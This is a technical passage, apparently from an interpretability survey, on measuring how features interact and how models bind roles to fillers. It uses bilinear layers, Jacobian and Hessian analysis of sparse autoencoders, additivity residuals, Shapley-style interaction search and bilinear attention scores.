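*TensorLens* (2026) describes an alternative that requires no retraining. It writes an ordinary transformer's entire computation on a given input as one linear operator, a fourth-order tensor that links every entry of every input token's vector to every entry of every output vector. The operator depends on the input, so "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" have different operators, and the products that distinguish the two sentences are part of computing the operator. An analyst would still have to explain why the operator changed between inputs, much as they would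 have to explain changes in the on–off pattern of a ReLU layer.

Training a small model makes more sense for studying how networks in general could combine roles and fillers, while conversion is more useful when the analyst needs a model close to a particular existing one. Both approaches have few results to build on. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability, including bilinear MLPs and *TensorLens*.

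### Roles and fillers across layers

Composing layers can represent role assignments that a single bilinear layer can't. Suppose a sentence says that the doctor or the nurse feared or frightened the other, and the task is to determine who is afraid. Let x₁ stand for noun order and x₂ for voice, with the same values as in the example for quadratic latents, and let x₃ be 1 for "feared" and −1 for "frightened":

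```

x₁   x₂   x₃   x₁x₂x₃
the doctor feared the nurse                1    1    1      1
the nurse frightened the doctor           −1    1   −1      1
the doctor was frightened by the nurse     1   −1   −1      1
the doctor frightened the nurse            1    1   −1     −1
```

The product is 1 when the doctor is afraid and −1 when the nurse is. Two bilinear layers can compute it. The first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and uses the constant to pass x₃ on, and the second multiplies x₁x₂ by x₃.

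No quadratic polynomial q gives the right sign for all eight combinations of order, voice and verb. If one did, x₁x₂x₃q would be positive for all eight. But its sum over the eight combinations is zero, because every term of x₁x₂x₃q has at least one coordinate raised to an odd power, so the term's positive and negative values cancel.

An analyst who examined only the second layer would find that the verb interacts with an unexplained feature. Tracing that feature back through the tree would show that it combines noun order with voice. Being able to trace features this way is the main advantage of analysing the whole network rather than each layer separately.

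The tree can also suggest binding where none exists. In the two four-feature networks compared above, the lower layers seem to pair fillers with roles in opposite ways, but the outputs are identical. So the analyst has to check that the output changes when the participants swap roles.

An analyst should also compare minimal pairs before and after truncation. ODT keeps the directions with the most weight in the tensor, and a product that matters only for role-swapped sentences may have little weight. Truncation could remove that product without changing overall accuracy.

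As of October 2026, no published result appears to show a binding circuit across layers. The χ-nets in the published experiments classify digits, Pearce and colleagues' negation circuit lies within one layer, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare networks without identifying a circuit for roles. One of the researchers who developed tensor similarity has also reported being unable to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small. A much smaller model trained on sentences about who feared or frightened whom would be a better starting point, because a network can answer correctly for all eight combinations of order, voice and verb only if its output depends on the three together.

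## Measuring interactions with Jacobians and Hessians

An analyst can trace products through the weights only if the network consists of polynomials, and most language models don't. In other models, the analyst can measure how a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. The Jacobian, which contains the first derivatives, gives the effect of each input feature on each output feature. The Hessian, which contains the second derivatives, shows whether one input feature changes the effect of another, as it does in a product. Researchers have developed a method based on the Jacobian for language models, but apparently not yet one based on the Hessian.

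### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Training one sparse autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output gives two sparse codes, but every active input latent may still affect every active output latent, which makes the layer's computation hard to describe. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train the two autoencoders together in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, with a penalty that encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

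Let x be the layer's input activation and z its latents, and let y be the output and u its latents. The map from z to u decodes z into an approximate activation x̂, runs the MLP on it and encodes the result. The Jacobian entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of uᵢ with respect to zⱼ. The training loss adds up three terms:

```
loss = error(x, x̂) + error(y, ŷ) + (λ / k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|
```

Both autoencoders use TopK with k active latents, so at most k² entries of the Jacobian are nonzero. Dividing the sum by k² turns it into an average over those entries. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary autoencoders.

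With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues compute only the k × k block for the active latents. To make this exact, they apply TopK to z once more before decoding. This leaves z unchanged but sets the derivative with respect to every inactive latent to zero. The chain rule then gives

```
Jᵢⱼ = Σ_ℓ Aᵢℓ φ′(aℓ) Bℓⱼ        A = E W₂        B = W₁ D
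```

The sum runs over the MLP's neurons. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's two weight matrices, D contains the active atoms of the first autoencoder, and E contains the encoder rows of the active output latents. Bℓⱼ is the effect of input feature j on neuron ℓ, φ′(aℓ) is the slope of the activation function at that neuron's input, and Aᵢℓ is the neuron's effect on output latent i. On the small model Pythia-70M, a pair of Jacobian autoencoders took 72 minutes to train and a single ordinary autoencoder took 33 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 9% to the time needed to train two.

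The main experiments used layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with k = 32 and 65,536 latents per autoencoder. The Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary autoencoders, and automated scores for how well a language model could explain the latents were about the same. Reconstruction was somewhat worse, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. A λ of about 0.5 gave a good compromise on Pythia-410M, and about 1 on Pythia-70M. In the two smaller models with results for the full range of λ, every quality measure got worse when λ rose above 1.

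Training could also reduce this penalty by shrinking all the entries without making the Jacobian sparser. To check for this, Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of the Jacobian. The L1 and L2 norms fell, but the norms from L4 upwards, which depend mainly on the largest entries, stayed roughly the same. Most of the change was therefore an increase in sparsity.

They also repeated the experiment on transformers with randomly reset weights. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that ordinary autoencoders score about as well for interpretability on random transformers as on trained ones, so a high score does not show that a method has found anything the model learned. With both types of autoencoder, however, the Jacobians were much sparser in trained models than in random ones, and the penalty also helped more in trained models. This is good evidence that the sparse connections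 partly reflect learned computation.

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested the method independently on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. They ranked the connections between input and output latents by importance, kept only the top n, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. Their score is the area under the curve of this change against n, so a lower score means that fewer connections are enough. Summed over all layers, the score was 8.5% lower for Jacobian autoencoders than for TopK autoencoders. It was 24.5% and 9.6% lower in the two middle layers, but 14.1% higher in the last layer. It was also much higher in the first layer in relative terms, probably because λ was poorly tuned there, but the scores in that layer were too small to affect the total. The overall gain is modest, and an analyst should expect to tune λ for each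 layer.

### A sum and a product with the same Jacobian

A sparse Jacobian shows which input features affect an output feature, but not how they combine. At z₁ = z₂ = 1, a sum and a product have the same first derivatives:

```
              value     Jacobian     Hessian

z₁ + z₂         2        (1, 1)       0   0
                                      0   0

z₁ · z₂         1        (1, 1)       0   1
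                                      1   0
```

The off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is the mixed second derivative, the rate at which the slope with respect to z₁ changes as z₂ changes. It is 1 for the product z₁z₂, whose slope is z₂, and 0 for the sum z₁ + z₂, whose slope is always 1.

Farnik and colleagues consider a related objection, that a derivative describes only small changes. They subtracted 1 from one input latent at a time, when the median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents, the output changed by about as much as the Jacobian predicted. In another sample, 88% of the curves relating one input latent to one output latent were straight lines, and another 10% were straight except for a jump. They conclude that the map between the latents is mostly linear.

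The test supports a weaker conclusion, because a product is also linear in each factor while the other stays fixed. Changing both latents reveals the difference:

```
                        z₁ + z₂     z₁ · z₂     Jacobian's prediction
subtract 1 from z₁        −1          −1                −1
subtract 1 from z₂        −1          −1                −1
subtract 1 from both      −2          −1                −2
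```

Farnik and colleagues also measured second derivatives, but only those taken twice with respect to the same latent. These derivatives are zero everywhere for a product of two latents.

Their summary statistics suggest that interactions occur. If the map were linear in all latents together, each Jacobian entry would have the same value on every token where both of its latents are active. Across three Pythia models, the average standard deviation of an entry was between 29% and 46% of its average absolute value. Since the response to any single latent is mostly close to a straight line, much of this variation presumably comes from other features, including some that the dictionary misses. The percentages are rough because half of the latent pairs occurred on six tokens or fewer.

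This suggests a first check that takes little compute for anyone who already has a pair of Jacobian autoencoders. The analyst can record an entry Jᵢⱼ over many tokens and regress it on the other input latents. If the layer multiplies zⱼ by zₖ, the entry should rise or fall with zₖ.

Other methods that assign one number to each connection have the same limitation. Fillingham and colleagues rank connections with integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of zero, z₁ and z₂ each receive ½ at the point (1, 1), whether the function is z₁·z₂ or ½(z₁ + z₂). In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the sparse features of one layer to predict those of the next and summarise the relation in a matrix with one weight for each pair of an earlier and a later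 feature. The matrix has no entry for the joint effect of two earlier features.

### The Hessian of a bilinear layer

For a bilinear layer, the second derivatives are the interactions that an analyst can already read from the weights. Write the input as x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ, and let Qᵢ be the symmetric interaction matrix for the encoder direction of output latent i. Before TopK, and leaving out the layer's own biases, the latent and its derivatives are

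```
uᵢ   = x̂ᵀ Qᵢ x̂ + constant
Jᵢⱼ  = 2 dⱼᵀ Qᵢ x̂
Hᵢⱼₖ = 2 dⱼᵀ Qᵢ dₖ
```

The factor 2 appears because x̂ occurs twice in the first line. The Jacobian still contains x̂, so it changes from token to token, whereas the Hessian contains only weights and atoms. Substituting the formula for x̂ into the second line shows how the two are related:

```
Jᵢⱼ = 2 dⱼᵀ Qᵢ b + Σₖ Hᵢⱼₖ zₖ
```

The Hessian and the Jacobian at z = 0 therefore determine the Jacobian on every token. For the AND gate x₁x₂, with one atom along each axis, the Jacobian is (z₂, z₁) and the Hessian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

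A mixed derivative can be nonzero even when the layer does not multiply two different features. Suppose the layer computes x₁² and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Then x₁ = z₁ + 0.6z₂, and its square contains the term 1.2z₁z₂. The layer only squares one direction, but the mixed derivative is 1.2 because the atoms overlap. Hessians between latents therefore depend on the quality of the dictionary as well as on the layer.

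### ReLU, GELU and gated layers

In a standard MLP, differentiating the formula for the Jacobian once more gives

```
Hᵢⱼₖ = Σ_ℓ Aᵢℓ φ″(aℓ) Bℓⱼ Bℓₖ
```

ReLU consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so φ″ is zero everywhere except at that point, where it is undefined. A ReLU layer therefore has a Hessian of zero at almost every input, even though it can compute interactions. In the earlier example, max(0, a + b − c) with c = 1, a and b interact at the kink, where the neuron switches on, so the derivatives at (1, 1) do not show the interaction.

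Smooth activation functions such as GELU, which the Pythia models use, spread the kink over a range of inputs. The Hessian is then nonzero, but its value at one point can still be misleading. The table compares the mixed derivative with respect to a and b at (1, 1) with the interaction calculated, as before, from the four outputs with both, one or neither of the features:

| Neuron | Mixed derivative at (1, 1) | Interaction |
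|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| GELU(a + b) | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| GELU(a + b − 1) | 0.24 | 0.68 |

For GELU(a + b), the mixed derivative at (1, 1) even has the opposite sign from the interaction. The two columns differ because the derivative describes tiny changes around (1, 1), while the interaction covers the whole square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For a smooth function, averaging the mixed derivative over this square gives exactly the interaction. To measure what happens when features are present or absent, an analyst should therefore average the Hessian over the square or compute the interaction directly from the four outputs. The next section extends the direct calculation to larger sets of features.

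In a gated layer, a neuron computes φ(g)·h from two linear functions g and h of the input. If gⱼ and hⱼ are the effects of feature j on these two functions, the neuron's mixed derivative is

```
φ′(g) (gⱼhₖ + gₖhⱼ) + φ″(g) h gⱼgₖ
```

The first term is the interaction of a bilinear neuron multiplied by the slope of the gate. Even with a ReLU gate, this term does not vanish while the gate is open. Hessians should therefore be more informative for gated layers than for ReLU layers. Farnik and colleagues implemented their Jacobian formula only for MLPs without gates, but they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to gated ones.

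### Counting the entries

With 32 active latents on each side, a token has 32 × 32 = 1,024 first derivatives. The Hessian of each output latent is a symmetric 32 × 32 table with 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 distinct entries, which makes 16,896 for all 32 outputs. Of these, 15,872 are mixed derivatives and 1,024 are taken twice with respect to the same latent. Using all 32,000 latents on each side would give about 16 trillion distinct second derivatives per token, so restricting to active latents matters even more for the Hessian than for the Jacobian.

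With that restriction, computing the Hessian of one MLP layer looks practical. In Pythia-410M, activations have 1,024 entries and the MLP has 4,096 neurons, so forming the matrices A and B takes about 268 million multiplications per token. The Jacobian then takes another 4 million. The Hessian can reuse A and B and would take about 70 million more, an increase of roughly a quarter. Training with a penalty on the Hessian would take more computation, because the optimiser would have to differentiate the second derivatives.

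### A penalty from image generation

*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) penalises mixed derivatives in image generators by adding the squares of the off-diagonal Hessian entries to the training loss. The aim is for each entry of the generator's input vector to control one aspect of the image regardless of the other entries.

Their estimate of this sum does not require the Hessian itself. It uses random vectors v whose entries are all +1 or −1:

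```
vᵀHv = Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ + Σ_{j≠k} vⱼvₖ Hⱼₖ
```

The first sum is the same for every v, because vⱼ² = 1. Any variation between vectors therefore comes from the mixed derivatives, and the variance equals twice the sum of their squares. For z₁·z₂, vᵀHv is 2 for the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −2 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the variance is 4. For z₁ + z₂, it is 0 for all four vectors. Peebles and colleagues usually sample only two vectors, and estimate each vᵀHv from the generator's outputs at z + 0.1v, z and z − 0.1v.

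Because these steps have a finite size, the estimate can respond to kinks in a ReLU network, but only to nearby ones. For max(0, a + b − 1) at (1, 1), the steps keep a + b between 1.8 and 2.2, so they never reach the kink at 1 and the estimate is zero. An analyst who uses this method on latents should choose steps comparable to the latents' usual values.

A sum of squares is also the wrong penalty for finding a few strong interactions. One interaction of size 1 and a hundred interactions of size 0.1 have the same sum of squares, so the penalty is the same for both. With a sum of absolute values, the penalty is 1 for the single interaction and 10 for the hundred small ones. Farnik and colleagues' penalty on the Jacobian uses absolute values, and a penalty meant to make the Hessian sparse would need to do the same.

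The image experiments also show that small mixed derivatives don't guarantee separate concepts. In scenes with two objects, one input entry of the fine-tuned generator controlled the colours of both, although the colours varied independently in the data. The penalty can also fall because the generator ignores some entries. When the generator had 12 input entries and the scenes varied in four ways, six entries ended up with almost no effect.

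### Theory based on vanishing mixed derivatives

If the mixed derivative of z₁ and z₂ is zero for all values, the slope with respect to z₁ never depends on z₂. The function must then be a function of z₁ plus a function of z₂. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders with this structure for whole blocks of latents:

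```
f(z) = f₁(z_A) + f₂(z_B) + …
```

For an image of two balls, each block could contain one ball's coordinates. They prove that an additive decoder that reconstructs the data perfectly must recover the true blocks, apart from their order and a change of coordinates within each block. Such a decoder can also generate an image with both balls high up, even if no training image shows this.

The proof requires each block's function to be sufficiently nonlinear, which rules out the linear decoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A linear decoder remains additive after any linear mixing of its latents, so additivity cannot identify the correct latents, and sparse autoencoders have to rely on sparsity instead. The latents must also vary continuously, which excludes features that are either present or absent.

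Lachapelle and colleagues note that the result extends to some multiplicative decoders, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. For positive values, log(z₁z₂) = log z₁ + log z₂, which has a mixed derivative of zero. Whether two features interact therefore depends on the scale of the output. Two features could have additive effects on a language model's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) and still interact in the probabilities, so reports of an interaction should state the scale used to measure it.

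Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow some interaction between concepts. They represent each concept by a block of latents and propose that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They define two blocks as having an interaction of at most order n if all derivatives of order n + 1 or higher that involve both blocks are zero. At n = 1, the blocks' contributions to the output add. At n = 2, a latent from one block may also multiply a latent from the other. They define n = 0 separately, to mean that two blocks never affect the same output at the same point.

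For n up to 2, Brady and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, an invertible model recovers the true concepts if interactions between its blocks have order at most n and interactions within each true concept have a higher order. A second theorem covers new combinations of known concepts. A function whose interactions between blocks have order at most n is a sum of separate functions of each block and a polynomial of degree at most n. A polynomial's values in a small region determine it everywhere, so the model's output on unseen combinations is also determined.

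Concepts can therefore be recovered even when they multiply each other, but a tensor product of a filler and a role fits the theorem's assumption poorly. If the filler is one block and the role another, then in f ⊗ r every entry of the filler multiplies every entry of the role, but no two entries of the filler multiply each other. The interaction is more complex between the blocks than within them, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires.

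The pattern fits better if each role–filler pair is one block. "Doctor as agent" and "nurse as patient" each contain products of filler and role components, and the two pairs are added together. This is only an analogy, because the theorem also requires invertibility, which fails here: doubling the filler while halving the role leaves their product unchanged. Still, it suggests that a search for blocks with vanishing mixed derivatives would tend to group each filler with its role, and that separating the filler from the role would require another method.

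Derivative penalties take too much computation beyond toy problems, so Brady and colleagues penalised attention instead. Their image decoder uses attention to combine the blocks, and the penalty applies when a pixel attends to more than one. Together with a penalty on the amount of information in the latents, this raised a Jacobian-based measure of how separately the blocks affect the image from 57% to 95% on simple sprites, and from 55% to 84% on CLEVR6, a dataset of rendered objects. The information penalty alone raised the measure to 93% and 80%, so it accounts for most of the improvement. They tested only whether the blocks captured separate objects, not whether the model handled new combinations.

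### Requirements for a language-model method

As of October 2026, no published method appears to penalise or sparsify Hessians between the latents of sparse autoencoders in a language model, although researchers have used a Hessian across tokens to find a subspace involved in binding (described in the section on attention). Based on the formulas above, a possible first step is to measure the Hessian for a pair of existing Jacobian autoencoders before training new ones with a penalty.

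The measurement should use output latents before TopK, because TopK makes latents jump to zero. These jumps are also why the Jacobian's predictions failed in some of Farnik and colleagues' tests. Each mixed derivative should be multiplied by the two latents' strengths, because zⱼzₖHᵢⱼₖ stays the same if training happens to double one latent's scale and halve its atom. Averaging the derivative over the latents' range from absent to present would avoid the errors in the GELU table.

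Two controls seem essential. The first is to compare against randomly reset weights, as Farnik and colleagues do, because any smooth nonlinear layer has some nonzero mixed derivatives. The second is to compute how much interaction overlapping atoms alone would produce, for instance by applying the same dictionary to a layer that only squares single directions. If a penalty then makes the Hessian sparser, comparing its norms would show whether a few interactions are now large relative to the rest or all of them have shrunk.

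Even a reliable Hessian would not necessarily show who treated whom. If a dictionary gives the two doctor–nurse sentences the same latents, every derivative computed from the decoded activation is the same. Evaluating φ′ and φ″ at the layer's real input instead could give different values, which would indicate that the activation contains information missing from the latents. A large mixed derivative between "doctor" and "nurse" would show only a conjunction, as a product of the two latents does.

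## Measuring how much of a model's behaviour depends on feature pairs

A Hessian describes small changes within one layer. The interaction calculated from four outputs, which earlier sections used for single neurons, also works for a whole model, where it takes four runs with the features switched on or off:

```
interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)
```

Here f is any number that describes the behaviour, such as the logit of a particular next word. For a sum the interaction is zero, while AND and OR give opposite signs:

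```
         both    first    second    neither    interaction
sum        2       1         1         0            0
AND        1       0         0         0            1
OR         1       1         1         0           −1
```

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) calls a positive value synergy and a negative value redundancy. In the OR case, the second feature contributes nothing once the first is present.

With more than two features, the result also depends on which of the other features are on, called the background. If f is the product doctor · agent · nurse · patient, doctor and agent interact only when nurse and patient are both on, which is one background in four. Any score for a larger set of features has to use some kind of average over backgrounds.

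### SAE Additivity Residuals

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. For a subset S of the 16, they subtract the contributions (strength times atom) of the latents outside S, run the rest of the model, and record the behaviour as g(S). They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gives the model's ordinary output.

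They then approximate g by a constant plus one coefficient for each latent in S. The SAE Additivity Residual SAR₁ is the share of g's variance across subsets that the best such approximation doesn't explain. SAR₂ also allows a coefficient for each pair of latents, SAR₃ adds one for each triple, and so on.

A theorem connects these residuals to interactions. Suppose each latent is in S with probability p, independently of the others, and let V be the variance of g. Then

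```
SAR_r = (1/V) Σ [p(1−p)]^|B| · (average interaction of B)²
```

where the sum runs over all groups B of more than r latents, |B| is the size of the group, and the average is over backgrounds. For a triple, the interaction is the corresponding alternating sum over eight on–off patterns. Ma and colleagues call the terms of the sum interaction energy.

For an AND of two latents with p = ½, g is 1 in one case out of four, so V is 3/16. The pair's energy is 1/16, which makes SAR₁ one third. An additive model thus explains two thirds of the variance of a pure conjunction, so a fairly clear AND can be present among other effects even when the residual is only a few percent. SAR₁ also depends on p. At p = ¾, it is 1/7 for the AND and 3/5 for the OR, although the interactions are still 1 and −1. Residuals are therefore comparable only when the researchers sampled subsets in the same way.

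A second theorem bounds the error that the best approximation of order r makes when ranking two random subsets. Putting them in the wrong order counts more when their behaviour differs more, and this weighted error cannot exceed SAR_r.

### Eighteen settings

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 latents, fitted their models on 256 and tested them on the other 128. They did this for Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours: copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object and greater-than comparison. In most cases, g was the difference between two logits.

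At layers 21 to 24, the median SAR₁ was between 0.015 and 0.082 in the 18 settings, so individual effects explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance. For the three behaviours that the researchers followed through all three models, the median at layer 8 or 9 was between 0.11 and 0.28. Features at a later layer have less remaining computation in which to interact, so the low values aren't due only to the quality of the latents.

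Ma and colleagues compared the latents with random rotations to separate the effect of the latents from that of the computation that follows them. A rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that have the same total and span the same subspace. The latents had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotations. For greater-than comparison in the same model, the medians were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

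The rotations may be at a disadvantage, however, because some of their extra interaction could come from activations unlike any that the model normally has. With three latents, for example, one such rotation turns the first contribution into −⅓ of itself plus ⅔ of each of the other two. Keeping only this mixture gives the first latent a negative strength, which the encoder never produces. With random rotations of 16 latents, about a third of the strengths fall below zero or above their original values. Repeating the comparison but removing only half of each contribution would nearly eliminate the negative strengths.

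Even in the latents' own coordinates, adding the 120 pairwise terms to the individual effects improved the ranking of held-out subsets in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers used each model to pick the subset with the highest g, the average shortfall from the best available subset fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range. Pairwise terms also did better than 120 randomly chosen triples, so not just any 120 extra coefficients would have helped as much. However, random triples are easy to beat if only a few triples matter.

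The two findings are compatible because the first compares coordinate systems and the second compares models within one system. In most settings, pairs accounted for 60% to 90% of the small residual left by the individual effects, but for Gemma's greater-than comparisons they accounted for 28%. An additive model is usually good enough for ranking the effects of latents at a late layer, while pairs matter more for choosing the best combination.

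A low reconstruction error does not mean that a dictionary's latents will combine predictably. Across six autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, the predicted direction of an effect tended to be wrong more often on prompts with a higher SAR₁ (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43). Reconstruction error was only weakly correlated with these mistakes (−0.11 to −0.01). SAR₁ also tends to grow with the number of latents, so comparisons between dictionaries should use the same number. For greater-than comparison in that model, it rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with 20.

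### Combining steering directions

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B. They took 16 published directions, each for a different layer between 12 and 30, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They fitted models on 512 combinations and tested them on another 512:

| Model | Unexplained variance | Rank correlation | Weighted ordering error |
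|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.144 |
| Individual effects and pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.061 |

Two aspects of the design probably contribute to the large residual. Adding a direction at layer 12 changes the activations to which the other directions are later added, and accuracy changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right. The result also varies by subject, with pairwise terms making the ranking worse in economics, engineering, law and mathematics, where the models had only 100 questions each. In law, the rank correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

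According to the paper's abstract, on five benchmarks pairwise models selected combinations that gave the correct answer a higher probability and stayed closer to the original behaviour. The body names and reports results for only one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, so no published numbers support the claim about all five.

### Searching without testing every pair

A hundred features form 4,950 pairs. Testing every pair with all other features off takes 5,051 runs: one with no features on, 100 with one on and 4,950 with two on. A dictionary of 16,000 latents forms 127,992,000 pairs, which is too many to test. However, perhaps 64 latents are active on one token, and these form only 2,016 pairs. The number of tests becomes a problem when an analyst wants to cover many tokens, or groups of more than two features.

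Shapley interaction indices have the same difficulty. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its players. The indices average the four-run interaction over backgrounds, and the version in *TN-SHAP-G* gives every background size the same total weight. For the four-feature product above, the interaction of doctor and agent is ⅓, because it is nonzero only at the largest of the three background sizes. Uniform sampling of subsets, as in SAR at p = ½, gives ¼. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a related index, Shapley–Taylor, which covers groups up to a chosen size, and Integrated Hessians, a counterpart based on second derivatives.

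An exact calculation for one pair among 20 features requires all 262,144 backgrounds. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) avoids listing them by fitting a tensor network to the model's responses. If the fitted function is linear in each feature separately, setting all the other features to a common value t makes the pair's interaction a polynomial in t of degree at most 18. Its values at 19 points then determine the average. The result is exact for the tensor network, but its accuracy for the original model depends on how well the network fits that model.

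*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for a few large interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs. It masks some of the words in a text, runs the model and records the output. It writes this output as a sum with one term for every group of words, where a term changes sign whenever one of its words is masked. For a pair, the term's coefficient is a quarter of the average interaction. SPEX assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero, and it chooses masks that add many coefficients together in each measurement. If only one coefficient in a measurement is large, further masks flip its sign in a pattern that identifies its group of words, much as an error-correcting code identifies a message despite noise.

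In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words gave "never" and "fails" each a positive score, while SPEX identified the double negative as an interaction. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when there is no small set of large interactions.

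*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features and groups of up to five. Measuring all pairs against one background takes only 5,051 runs, so SPEX is worthwhile mainly for larger groups, of which there are about 79 million, or for many more features. ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs about tenfold by training decision trees to imitate the model's responses to masks and reading the interactions from the trees. It relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues observed in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task: when a group of features had a large interaction, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature did too. A newer method, ProxySHAP, corrects the remaining error of such trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports that ProxySHAP was the most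 accurate method on 54 datasets, with both small and large numbers of runs.

Role assignments can break the regularity behind ProxySPEX. In the earlier example about who feared or frightened whom, the answer was the product of noun order, voice and verb, each equal to 1 or −1. If an analyst switches each of these between its two versions, no single factor or pair has an average effect, so SAR₁ and SAR₂ are both 1. Decision trees that add one split at a time then have no basis for choosing the first split. SPEX does not require the smaller groups to have effects, so it could in principle find the triple.

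The features in the two SPEX papers are mostly words, sentences, image patches and training images. In one experiment, Butler and colleagues instead used the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers, and the researchers could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions than when they modelled only individual effects. Neither paper tests sparse autoencoder latents.

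### Interactions that arise after the representation

An interaction in behaviour can arise anywhere between the features and the output, including the final softmax. Suppose the model chooses between two words, and each of two features adds 2 to the difference between their logits. The probability of the first word is then:

| Logit difference with neither feature | Neither | One | Both | Interaction in probability |
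|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

The same two features look redundant in one context and synergistic in the other. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by using logits, but the layers between the autoencoder and the logits can still create interactions.

Two parts of a single feature's contribution can interact, by the same definition as two features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each latent's contribution into a part along the activations' main direction of variation and a perpendicular part. For 50 latents in Pythia-1.4B, removing the parts separately increased the model's prediction error by totals of 0.564 and 2.347, which add up to 2.911. Removing both parts together increased it by 2.676, less than that sum.

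The interaction may also come from a later layer that uses an additive code. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* examines a two-layer transformer trained to look up facts about entities. The first layer writes an approximately additive "address" for the entity and the relation, and the second finds the matching fact by multiplying activations from different tokens. Switching the entity and relation features on and off in the first layer's output could therefore reveal a strong interaction, even though the first layer combines them almost additively.

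Conversely, a representation can encode roles even if its latents don't interact in their effects on behaviour. For example, a "doctor as agent" latent might raise the logit of "doctor" as the answer to "who treated the patient?", while a "nurse as agent" latent raises the logit of "nurse". If these effects add exactly, SAR₁ is zero.

Subject–verb agreement depends on which noun is the subject, but Ma and colleagues do not compare prompts in which two nouns swap positions. Such a comparison would need care, because switching the same latents can have different effects in the two sentences if they differ in the rest of the activation or in the activations at other tokens.

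## Finding binding between tokens in attention

The switching experiments in the previous section acted on the latents of a single token, but in text the two things to be bound are often at different tokens. In "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", each name and each country has its own activation. To answer where Bob lives, the model has to relate the activation for "Bob" to the one for "Thailand". Attention does this, and its scores are sums of products of features from the two tokens.

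### The attention score as a sum of products

Let x be the activation at the current token and y the activation at an earlier token. An attention head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get a query and y by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score is their dot product, divided by the square root of the number of entries, d:

```
s = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d = xᵀ M y        M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d
```

A softmax over all the candidate tokens turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then applies a linear map to each token's activations and takes the weighted sum of the results.

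The score is bilinear. Because x and y are different vectors, the antisymmetric part of M also affects it, unlike in a bilinear layer.

A sparse autoencoder writes the activations as x = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e and y = b + Σ z′ⱼdⱼ + e′, where e and e′ are the reconstruction errors. Multiplying out gives

```
s = Σᵢⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ)  +  Σⱼ z′ⱼ (bᵀ M dⱼ)
    +  Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢᵀ M b)  +  bᵀ M b  +  terms with e or e′
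```

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion without the error terms. As in a bilinear layer, the first bracket depends only on the weights and the atoms. The first two terms on the second line are the same for every candidate token, so the softmax cancels them. Apart from the errors, attention therefore depends on the products and on the second term, which makes some tokens attract attention whatever the query is.

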